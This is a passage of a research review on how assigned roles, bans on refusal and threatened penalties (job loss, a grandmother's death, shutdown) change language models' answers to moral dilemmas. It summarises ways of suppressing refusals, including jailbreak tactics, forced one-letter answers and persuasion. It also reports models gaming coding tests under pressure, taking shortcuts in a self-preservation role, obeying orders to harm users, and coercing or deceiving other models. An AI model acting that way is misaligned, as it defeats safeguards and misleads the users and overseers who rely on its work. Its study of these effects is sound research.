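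Models seem to learn much of what they need to play roles during pre-training. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main differences between roles in a version of Gemma that had not been post-trained. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for particular traits form early in pre-training and still work for steering the finished model. Most likely, pre-training gives a model its range of characters, and post-training affects how easily a prompt can bring out each one's values.

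### When a role reverses a preference

The persona version of the Moral Machine shows how a role can change a model's actual choices. For each of nine scenario features, such as the age or social status of the people at risk, Kim and colleagues calculated how much it changed the chance of being spared. A positive value for social status, for instance, means the model tends to save the person of higher status. They then compared opposite roles by the distance between their two sets of nine values. Two roles would be 0.48 apart if they differed by 0.16 on every feature, or by 0.48 on one feature and not at all on the rest.

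GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart, a much larger gap than between most other pairs of roles given to that model. Among human participants, politics made little difference, and age and gender mattered most. With no role, GPT-4o preferred to save people of higher social status, but as a progressive it preferred to save those of lower status. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reversed their preferences more often than GPT-4o did. No human group in the comparison reversed any of the nine preferences.

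The progressive role did not make GPT-4o a better stand-in for progressives. With no role, its preferences were a distance of 0.85 from those of human participants as a whole, but in the progressive role they were 1.16 from those of progressive participants. It seems to have exaggerated how much politics matters to these choices. But some roles brought it closer to the people they described. In the role of an older person, its preferences were 0.71 from those of older participants. Kim and colleagues used only one wording for assigning roles, and a different one might produce a smaller gap.

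### Values that persist across roles

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*. They assigned 200 randomly generated personas to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each persona combined details such as age, income, occupation, religion and country. The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a questionnaire on personal values, choosing from six options for each item.

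On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option whatever the persona, and in some cases more than 95% did. Two further sets of 200 personas gave almost identical results. Answers about harm and fairness varied least, with around 90% falling on two neighbouring options, compared with 62% to 68% for authority, purity and loyalty to one's group. Religion had a large effect on how much a persona valued tradition, with scores ranging from 2.48 for people with no religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians, but only a small effect on concern for everyone's welfare. Sex made almost no difference to anything.

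Costa and colleagues' figures show much the same pattern. In 13 of their 15 models, susceptibility was lower for both harm and fairness than for any of the other three foundations. This may be partly because ratings for harm and fairness are already close to the top of the scale, which leaves them less room to vary.

Lee and colleagues told the models to always choose a specific option, which could have made the answers more uniform. To check, they compared each model's rankings of the values with and without personas and found that they closely matched. But that comparison changed the role, not the answer format, so it can't show what the models would have said if they had been free to hedge.

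The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Lee and colleagues' personas did not include political views, the attribute that changed GPT-4o's choices most in the Moral Machine. Each persona also combined many attributes, whereas Kim and colleagues gave the model one at a time. A role may also reverse a preference for saving high-status people, which many would disown, more easily than a model's objection to hurting a defenceless animal.

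Ordinary demographic roles mostly don't change how much weight a model gives to harm and fairness, but unscrupulous roles reduce it. Costa and Vicente had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and a Qwen model, none of them retrained, answer the questionnaire as eight vicious characters, including a gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard. The models' scores on both values were consistently low.

A model with stable values may still answer the trolley problem differently from one role to the next, because somebody dies whether or not it throws the switch. It could rate harm as extremely relevant in every role, yet throw the switch as a signal controller and refuse to as a priest.

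## Forbidding refusal and limiting the permitted answers

A model playing a signal controller can still decline to say whether it would throw the switch, so testers who want an answer every time add an instruction about how to reply. The table lists four such instructions with invented examples, starting with the mildest.

| Instruction | Example | Default replies it rules out | Replies it still permits |
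|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a choice | "Which would you do?" | Discussion that stops short of a choice | Refusals, conditions, a third course of action |
| Accept only a label | "Reply with A or B only." | Hedges, conditions, third courses, refusals in words | A bare choice |
| Forbid set phrases | "Don't say that you are an AI." | Refusals that use those phrases | Refusals in other words, hedges |
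| Forbid evasion | "You must not avoid the question." | Refusals and hedges in any words | A choice with reasons |

The instructions are ordered by how explicitly they forbid refusal, not by how much they restrict the answer. "Reply with A or B only" doesn't mention refusal, but a model can't refuse, add a disclaimer, or suggest that both options are bad without breaking the required format.

Forbidding set phrases has limited effect because models can decline in other ways. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified refusals from 16 models. It found that 22% to 34% of the Qwen models' refusals were implicit, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out an alternative task in 67% of its refusals. A ban on "I can't" would prevent few of these replies, and a program that searches for such phrases would miss most of them.

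Asking for a choice, however, usually produces one. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. One part of the study asked the models what they would do and let them answer in their own words, and two judge models sorted the replies. Both judges found a commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. The exceptions included replies to two dilemmas about vets, which some companies' models refused to answer and which Huang analysed separately.

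Huang's main finding is that restricting replies to "yes" or "no" can distort them. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?", but many models were inconsistent. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased when Huang compared its answers to opposite questions, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict when neutral letters stood for the verdicts. Biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, which are also those where testers are most tempted to force an answer.

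### Why a ban can work

Developers train chatbots both to follow instructions and to decline some requests. A prompt that forbids refusal puts these aims in conflict, because declining would break the instruction. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this "competing objectives" and used it to explain why many jailbreaks worked.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on harmful requests. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal led GPT-4 to answer some requests it would normally have declined. When they reversed the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers, it answered none, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the presence of a list. They suggested that the rules make the usual openings of a refusal less likely, and that once a reply has begun as an answer, the model's training on ordinary text favours continuing it. They inferred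 this from the models' replies and did not look inside the models.

*Minionese* (2026) recounts that Arditi and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that controls refusal. Removing it suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes models refuse harmless ones. Others have since found many such directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that a single direction is not enough to explain the different ways models decline. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A prompt that forbids refusal might likewise stop a model from writing "As an AI, I can't choose" without affecting whatever made it reluctant, although none of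 this work was about moral dilemmas.

Restricting the answer to a label can also suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, concentrating on those that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused when it saw no answer options. Nearly all of the model's refusals began with "I". With the options added, the probability that its reply would begin with "I" was about 0.5. Telling it that the question was multiple-choice and had one correct answer made little difference (0.34 to 0.52), but telling it to reply with only a letter cut the probability to about 0.05.

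To find out why, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter. (Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another.) The probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that selecting a letter competes with refusing. But the rise was small, and it did not occur in the other model they tested, Qwen3 8B, or when the system prompt demanded a letter. The effect may also be quite different in size for trolley problems, which have no agreed answer and are harmless to discuss, whereas the questions in this test had correct answers and were refused because they were dangerous.

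### An ethics expert who must not evade

The best example of a ban on refusal in a dilemma test is *Pull or Not to Pull?* by Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025). They tested 14 models from six companies, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 27 trolley problems. The system prompt told the model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer without evasion. The model could answer only "Yes" (pull the lever) or "No", followed by an explanation. The scenario came next, with another order to answer.

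Nine of the ten versions of the prompt gave the expert a moral outlook, such as utilitarianism or family loyalty. The tenth, called "Default", gave none. Each of the 14 models responded to 27 scenarios under all ten versions, for a total of 3,780 decisions.

| Outlook | Answered "Yes" | Distance from human votes | Explanation contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 0.82 | 5% |
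| Virtue ethics | 80% | 0.73 | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 0.72 | 6% |
| Fairness | 67% | 0.68 | 6% |
| Default | 66% | 0.76 | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 0.77 | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 0.76 | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 0.75 | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 0.74 | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 0.78 | 9% |

The outlook strongly affected the answers, with utilitarian experts pulling the lever more than twice as often as experts loyal to their families. Deontological experts contradicted themselves most, often by stating a rule against harming innocent people and then pulling the lever. Ding and colleagues recommend fairness, altruism and virtue ethics as the outlooks that best combine decisiveness, consistency and agreement with people. When no outlook was specified, even the models closest to human opinion sided with the majority in only 59% of scenarios.

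The distance from human votes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a model says "Yes" with probability *p* and a share *q* of people do, the standard formula is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). It gives 0 when *p* and *q* are equal. In the original trolley problem, 73% of voters pulled the lever. A model that always pulls it scores −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, even though it agrees with the majority. A model therefore scores worse for being more decisive than a divided public, although the prompt told it to be decisive.

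"Yes" is not always the utilitarian answer, although Ding and colleagues treat the average as a measure of utilitarian preference. In one scenario they discuss, pulling the lever saves your best friend and kills five strangers. "Yes" also always means pulling the lever, so the results don't distinguish a willingness to act from a bias towards a particular word, of the kind Huang found.

The main limitation for studying the ban is that every version of the prompt includes it. The "Default" version removes the moral outlook but keeps the expert role, the ban and the restriction to two answers. Ding and colleagues describe it as a baseline for the models' "unprompted ethical inclinations", but it cannot show how often the models would have hedged or refused, or which option they would have chosen without pressure. They also switched off safety filters where they could to minimise refusals, so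 the ordinary products might refuse prompts that the models answered in the study.

Ding and colleagues appear to have tried each combination only once, since the number of decisions equals the number of combinations. The models ran at their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so a second run could have reversed the close decisions. The number of answers is also uncertain. The paper reports that 81% of answers favoured saving the best friend under family loyalty, but no share of 14 answers rounds to 81%. It would take at least 16 answers to produce that figure, and the paper's table of individual decisions has columns for 15 models.

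### Did people and models answer the same questions?

The human votes come from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a browser game by Neal Agarwal in which players either pull the lever or do nothing. Ding and colleagues list the scenarios beside the votes. Readers can compare these scenarios with the original texts in an unofficial copy of the game's code on Hugging Face.

The first five scenarios match in substance. Levels 6 to 12 and 18 to 27 do not, and many of them leave out what happens if you pull the lever. These are some of the clearest differences:

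| Level | Scenario in the paper | Scenario in the game | Pulled the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | You can save a rich man by paying a $1,000,000 bribe | A rich man offers you $500,000 to divert the trolley onto someone else | 56% |
| 7 | Five lobsters are on the track, and they are sentient | Five lobsters or one cat | 84% |
| 9 | Five vegetarians or one carnivore | Five people who tied themselves to the track or one who tripped onto it | 21% |
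| 10 | Five people or your mother | Five people die either way, but the lever speeds up the trolley and might make it less painful | 72% |

In the game, 72% of players voted for a quicker death for people who could not be saved. The paper's list presents this as 72% of people being willing to kill their own mother to save five strangers.

The copy might differ from the version online when Ding and colleagues collected the votes in June 2025. But Know Your Meme's *Test Your Touch With Humanity In 'Absurd Trolley Problems' Browser Game* (2022) also mentions the lobsters, the cat, and the five people who tied themselves down. The paper's results mention a cat and a $500,000 bribe, neither of which is in its list.

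The most likely explanation is that the models were given something close to the game's texts and that the list is wrong. In that case the comparison with human votes may still be sound, but it is meaningless for most of the scenarios if the models were given the texts in the list. The figures for sacrificing yourself to save five people also conflict, with 38% of voters willing to do it in the list and public support at 82% in the results. Until someone reruns the study and publishes the exact prompts, its figures for agreement with people deserve little weight. The large differences between outlooks are more credible because they don't depend on the votes.

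### Adding a third and a fourth option

A prompt that forbids evasion treats any reply other than the two options as an evasion, even though such a reply is sometimes a better answer. Suppose a journalist must either publish a story that would expose a source or drop it and leave the public in danger. A model might suggest publishing the warning without the details that identify the source. A tester using a two-option format would never see this reply.

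Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested how often people and models choose an alternative to both sides of a dilemma when one is available. They wrote 307 two-option dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. To each they added a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and an option that reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in a person or principle that the original options had ignored. People wrote the extra options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma, with the options in random order.

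| Who chose | Chose an added option written by people | Chose an added option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Models may prefer options written by a model, or GPT-5 may have written better ones. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right. The figures for options written by people are the safer guide to how models respond. Random guessing would select one of the two added options half the time, so 41% does not suggest that models especially favored them. Still, models chose neither original option in about two fifths of cases, and a two-option test would have recorded each of those cases as support for one side or the other.

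The added options also changed which values the models appeared to hold. Choi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the values behind each choice. In the dilemmas based on films, moving from two options to four raised the share for wisdom in GPT-5's choices by 8.4 percentage points and lowered the share for freedom by 7.1 points.

The wording of the prompt exaggerated the effect. It asked the models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the helpfulness criterion favours a compromise. When Choi and colleagues retested 12 models with a neutral prompt, all of them chose the added options less often. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 66.1% to 53.4%. All 12 still chose the added options at least 38% of the time.

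These results are compatible with those of Dickerson and colleagues, whose models rarely chose to flip a coin for the kidney. A coin flip leaves the decision to chance, but a compromise is a decision to do something else, so models can be reluctant to express indecision and still choose a third course of action when someone offers one. They can also devise compromises when asked. Human judges preferred GPT-5's compromises overall 58% of the time and those written by people 29%. Choi and colleagues did not test how often models would suggest a compromise without being asked.

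Limiting the permitted answers loses less information in a classic trolley problem, because the story already rules out every option but two. People and models also rarely chose the added options in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security. Limiting answers is likely to lose the most information in realistic dilemmas, where someone could do things the tester hasn't listed.

### When a ban is worth using

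The argument for banning refusals is that it makes results comparable. Suppose one model answers all 27 scenarios and another declines the ten it finds hardest. Their average answers then cover different sets of scenarios, and a difference between the averages may have nothing to do with the models' values. A ban fills in the missing answers and puts models in the same position as the players of Agarwal's game, who had two buttons and no way to object to the question.

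However, a complete table of answers can make models look more comparable than they are. One model may have said "Yes" even if it had been free to refuse, while another may have refused or offered a compromise, and the table doesn't show the difference. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a related finding by Góral and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice questions with only wrong answers. Models trained to be helpful and safe tended to pick a wrong answer instead of pointing out the problem.

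Forbidding refusal has little benefit with recent models and familiar dilemmas. Huang got a commitment in nearly every reply by asking for a decision in free text, and advises testers to record the rest as uncommitted instead of forcing an answer. Forbidding refusal is more useful with models that often decline, or when the human data also come from a forced choice.

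## Threatening a penalty for declining

Threatening a penalty gives a model a reason to answer without changing which answers the prompt accepts. Suppose a tester orders a model to choose between throwing the switch and leaving it alone, then repeats the prompt with a warning that the tester will fail a course if the model doesn't choose. The penalty's effect is the difference in how often the model chooses under the two prompts. Few experiments have made this comparison, and the most complete one used political statements and models that are now old.

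### Who suffers if the model declines

| Who suffers | Invented example | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "If you don't choose, we'll delete you." | Characters in human writing usually try to survive |
| The user | "If you don't choose, I'll fail my ethics course." | Choosing helps the person the model is there to help |
| A third party | "If you don't choose, a stranger will be killed." | Choosing prevents a death |

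If threatening a penalty has any effect, one explanation is that the model continues a pattern from human writing, as The Washington Post said of DAN. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, found some evidence for this while preparing a bargaining experiment. They had models decide whether the target of a threat should give in, and some of the threats were pointless, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models often favored giving in to pointless threats as much as to serious ones, while some models seemed inclined never to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that training text contains very few pointless threats. Somebody who threatens to bake extremely salty bread probably has a reason to think the target would mind, so a reader would expect the threat to work. The experiments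 used older GPT models, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing pointless threats from serious ones.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions and that the model largely acquired in pre-training. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger each time Claude failed at a coding task with impossible requirements. When the researchers strengthened it artificially, Claude cheated more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A threat could therefore influence a reply that never mentions it. The experiments were about cheating and blackmail, not moral dilemmas, and they don't show whether the model feels anything.

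A second explanation is that developers train chatbots to prevent harm. If a model treats the warning about the stranger as true, answering a hypothetical question is a very easy way to save a life. On this explanation, the response should be weaker when only the model suffers. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark that tests when people and models depart from imperfect rules, supports this indirectly. People departed from the rules more often when they stood to gain personally (20.1% of the time, up from 10.9%), whereas GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss almost never did. *GAIN* attributes the difference to post-training that discourages self-serving behaviour. A model that ignores a personal reward may also ignore a personal punishment, but this result covers only rewards.

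The model may also treat the threat as part of a game, as with DAN's tokens, and try not to lose. But a threat that people will die unless a chatbot discusses a trolley problem is implausible, so the model might instead conclude that it is being tested and behave more carefully.

Testers could tell these explanations apart by changing the threat. If the model is continuing a familiar pattern, a pointless threat should work about as well as a serious one. If it is trying to prevent harm, threatening a stranger's death should work better than threatening the model's own deletion. If it is playing a game, calling the penalty fictional should make little difference. No published study seems to have made all three comparisons with moral dilemmas.

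### A lost job and a dying grandmother

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, came closest to isolating the effect of a penalty. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models this test, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

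In January 2024 they put all 62 statements to ten models at five levels of force:

| Level | What the prompt added to the question and the four options |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | An instruction to answer with the label only |
| 3 | Level 2, plus a statement that the model has to pick one of the four |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a warning that the user will otherwise lose their job |
| 5 | Level 4, plus a warning that the user's grandmother will die |

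Comparing levels 3 and 4 is useful here because only the penalty changes. Röttger and colleagues based the two warnings on jailbreaks that exploit a model's objective of being harmless, the second explanation above. They set the temperature to zero so that repeating a prompt would give the same reply. A program counted a reply as valid if it picked exactly one option.

| Model | Valid replies at level 1 | What happened at levels 2 to 5 |
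|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Few or no valid replies at any level |
| GPT-3.5, older version | 0% | At least 80.6%, rising with the level of force |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 1.6% (one reply) | At least 80.6%, with 98.4% at level 4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Most valid replies at level 2 |
| Llama 2, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied at levels 2 and 3, stopped complying at 4 and 5 |
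| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 75.8% | 100% at every level |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 71.0% | Most valid replies at level 2 |

The older GPT-3.5 is the clearest case of a model that answered more often as the pressure increased. Mistral 7B version 0.1 had already reached its maximum answer rate with the plain instruction to give a label. Zephyr and the other Mistral model answered most often with that instruction and less often with the more forceful ones. The instructions made the Llama 2 models answer more often, but the threats reversed that increase.

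Röttger and colleagues don't explain why Llama 2 stopped complying. Mentioning a death or a lost job may have made an innocuous question look risky to a very cautious model. Llama 2 reacted similarly to roles in the Moral Machine.

GPT-4's resistance is harder to interpret. It ignored the instruction to give a label as well as the threats, so it wasn't resisting penalties in particular. The subject probably mattered too. Engel and colleagues found that GPT-4 readily decided moral dilemmas, but here it would not take a side on taxation, even when told that answering would save a grandmother. Testers therefore can't apply these percentages to trolley problems, where developers have less reason to train for neutrality than they do in party politics.

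Two of the researchers read 100 invalid replies from level 1, ten from each model. In 95, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion. But 63 went on to argue for both sides and 22 argued for one side, while only 6 refused to provide an answer. If a threatened penalty turns one of the 22 one-sided replies into a valid "agree", it may have changed the format of the reply more than the model's willingness to take a position.

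The researchers also tested whether small changes in wording affected the answers. They used ten wordings, asking the newer GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B version 0.1 for their "view" or their "thoughts", for example, and kept the warning about the lost job in every prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14. Some changes in wording moved a model further across the test's political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

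The threat evidently produced answers, but they were unstable. Röttger and colleagues didn't repeat the ten wordings without the threat, so the threat may not have caused the instability.

The researchers also tried a more natural way of getting an opinion. They asked the same two models to write free text, such as a blog post or a reply to a podcast host, and take a clear stance for or against each statement. GPT-3.5 took a side in 91% of these replies with no mention of anyone's job, compared with 98% in the multiple-choice test with the threat. The settings may have helped, since a podcast guest, like a signal controller, has to give an answer. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in free text, and no statement showed the opposite change.

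The study used only one wording for each threat. It always mentioned the grandmother together with the job, so it can't separate the effect of threatening harm to a third party from that of threatening harm to the user. It also didn't test any penalties that fell on the model.

### Shutdown threats in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated all five levels with moral dilemmas or with 2026 models. Two smaller experiments have tested shutdown threats in situations with a moral choice.

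*Do LLMs have a conscience?* is a forum post about a one-week project from June 2025 by two researchers who were new to the field. They wrote 102 scenarios in which a company's chatbot advises someone in difficulty and must recommend either an option that helps the person or one that exploits them for the company's benefit. In one condition, the system prompt contained no order from management. In another, the chief executive ordered the chatbot to recommend the harmful option, and in a third, the same order came with a threat of permanent shutdown.

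| Condition | GPT-4o chose the helpful option | Claude Sonnet 4 chose the helpful option |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 53.9% | 85.3% |
| Order | 0% | 62.7% |
| Order and shutdown threat | 1.0% | 75.5% |

The order alone made GPT-4o recommend the harmful option every time, so adding the threat could not increase its compliance. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed less often when the threat accompanied the order. The difference was 13 scenarios, each run once, so it could partly be chance. When the prompt let Claude reason first, it chose the helpful option about 90% of the time with or without the threat, and its reasoning occasionally mentioned that it might be in a test. This experiment threatened a penalty for the wrong choice, whereas a dilemma test threatens one for not choosing, but comparing an order alone with an order plus a penalty is still the right way to measure the threat's effect.

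Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped to make the results look clean. The pressure ranged from none to a threat of shutdown, with a tight deadline, an impossible task, and repeated failure with criticism in between. Every reply had to end by choosing A or B.

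When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in one of 700 replies, so no kind of pressure made much difference. When prompted to assume human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700. In that role, DeepSeek took the shortcut in 25% of conversations with no pressure and 65% under the shutdown threat, though each percentage is based on only 20 conversations. Four of the seven models never took a shortcut in either role.

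The effect of a threat may therefore depend on the role that comes with it. A character with a drive to survive has something to lose, and the prompt given to DeepSeek had practically spelled out how such a character would react. This means a tester can't work out the combined effect of a three-part prompt by adding up the separate effects of the role and the penalty. The result also shows that a penalty can change which option a model picks, even when the format already guarantees a choice.

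### When criticism does more than a threat

Ozer and Nti then gave five of the models real coding work. Each of the 20 small tasks had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said a task would be accepted once all five tests passed. No honest solution could pass all five, so a model had to either leave one test failing or cheat.

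Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated often, and the kind of pressure mattered:

| Pressure | Share of attempts in which these three models cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Threat of shutdown | 67% |
| Repeated failure and criticism | 86% |

Ozer and Nti suggest that the models treated an explicit shutdown threat as a sign of a test, but treated criticism as a normal part of work. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The finding that the "desperate" pattern in Claude grows with each failure would also explain why criticism had more effect, even if the models did not treat the threat as a sign of a test.

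The comparison is exploratory because Ozer and Nti separated the two kinds of pressure only after seeing the results. Their registered plan was to combine them, and the combined effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. With 120 attempts at each level, the 18-point rise under criticism is probably not a fluke, but someone should repeat the experiment before testers rely on it.

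A plain instruction had a much larger effect than either kind of pressure. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that the model should report any conflict, all seven models stopped cheating, with no cases in 280 attempts.

In the same study, Ozer and Nti gave the models a standard questionnaire on impatience, in which each item offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised the measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold after the model had already answered once. They argue that the model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If they are right, then when a tester asks the plain question first and threatens the model only if it hedges, part of the threat's apparent effect may come from asking twice. The tester can avoid this problem by starting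 a new conversation for each condition.

### Exam questions and persuasion

Some users believe that threats make models work better. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (2025), using 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They compared a plain prompt with eight variations in five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini Flash. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt.

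The variations covered all three kinds of victim. In some, the model would be shut down, punched or reported to HR for a wrong answer, and in another the user would kick a puppy. One said that the question was very important to the user's career, and two offered tips, of a thousand and a trillion dollars. The last cast the model as an expert who desperately needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and whose predecessor had been killed for careless work.

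None of the variations had a meaningful effect across the models. Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant, and 14 of those were for the two Gemini models. The largest improvement was about ten percentage points, when Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the engineering questions with the cancer story in the prompt. That prompt combined a role, a reward and a threat, so we can't tell which of them helped.

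Results on individual questions varied much more. Changing the prompt raised accuracy by up to 36 points on some questions and lowered it by up to 35 on others, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit. With so many comparisons, the largest gaps will be partly due to chance. A user who tries a threat on one question can easily conclude that threats work, or that they backfire.

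We can learn little from these results about whether a threat would stop a model from declining. A threat can't make a model answer a physics question it doesn't know the answer to, whereas a model that hedges on the trolley problem is already able to write "I would throw the switch" and only has to be willing to. The penalties were also for wrong answers rather than for declining, and a trolley problem has no agreed right answer.

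The shutdown threat was written as a forwarded email, and both Gemini models did markedly worse with it on the engineering questions because they responded to the email instead of answering. In a dilemma test, the threat would have lowered the commitment rate.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group at Wharton, did measure willingness. It used requests that Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes refuse. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied with 51.3% of prompts that used one of seven principles of persuasion and 35.3% of similar prompts that did not. The principles included deference to authority and consistency with earlier commitments but not punishment, so the 16-point difference does not estimate the effect of a penalty.

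It does show that social cues in a prompt can still change whether a recent model complies. The researchers think the most plausible reason is that models learn from human text how people respond to such cues. But the models sometimes noticed the attempt to influence them, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up. A threat is harder to disguise than a compliment, so models may notice threats more often.

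### Threats from another model

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that threaten other models. In three of its five settings, one model asked another to approve something it should reject: a plan that raised data-protection problems, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered method. The reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers told the first model to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could impose costs on the reviewer or put a named person at risk of harm.

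| Instruction to the first model | Rise in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 |
| Persuade | 18.9 |
| Coerce | 5.7 |

On average, coercion had no detectable effect on the data-protection reviews, partly because some models would not coerce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 95% of the time. In runs where the first model did attempt coercion, approvals rose by 15 points.

Even that figure probably overstates the effect of the threats. They nearly always came with arguments, and 42% of the coercion conversations also contained a false claim. The reviewer also had more chances to approve than in the baseline runs, where a rejection ended the conversation. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its conversations and won approval in 18%, but Claude Opus 4.6 won approval just as often while almost never making threats.

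When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they identified the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their assessment. They did this even when the threat was to a named person, which counts somewhat against the idea that models give in because they aim to prevent harm. No reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving a proposal, but Smith and colleagues point out that a reviewer might have given in and used the arguments as a face-saving excuse, as people and states do.

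Threats worked better in a fourth setting, where two models negotiated a meeting time for their users. The coercing model got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. In another 44.7% of the coercive runs, the two models never agreed on a time.

The reviewers had a written standard for what to reject, while the negotiators could pick either meeting time as long as they agreed. A trolley problem is like the negotiation in that no rule makes either option correct. Threats might therefore affect answers to a dilemma more than the reviewers' composure suggests. But a model that declines to answer a user's dilemma loses nothing comparable to a meeting.

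### How much a penalty adds to a ban

For most recent models and familiar dilemmas, a penalty probably adds very little, because the models already almost always choose. When Huang simply asked for a choice, a penalty could have raised the commitment rate by at most 2.5 points. GPT-4o also rarely failed to choose in Kim and colleagues' tests.

Instructions without a penalty also account for most of the drop in refusals in more reluctant models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used an offensiveness task in which no prompt contained a threat. Gemma 2 9B refused about 40% of the time when the prompt left the form of the answer open, but 13% of the time across all prompts, including stricter ones that demanded an answer.

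A penalty can have more effect on models that decline often, and some models still do. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused at very high rates when it had to choose between a safe option and a gamble. But a penalty may make a cautious model more cautious, as it did with Llama 2. *GAIN* found something similar with GPT-5, which referred the decision to someone else 31% of the time with no pressure and between 54% and 72% of the time under various kinds of pressure. In a dilemma test, those replies would count as declining.

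The evidence is consistent with an average effect of a few points, positive or negative depending on the model. It does not rule out a large effect in a particular model, like the rise in the older GPT-3.5, or in a particular role, like the one that gave DeepSeek a drive for self-preservation. A tester who only wants an answer can usually leave the penalty out. A tester who wants to know what threats do needs to compare a prompt that includes the penalty with one that omits it but keeps the same role and ban.

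## Designing and scoring a test of the three parts

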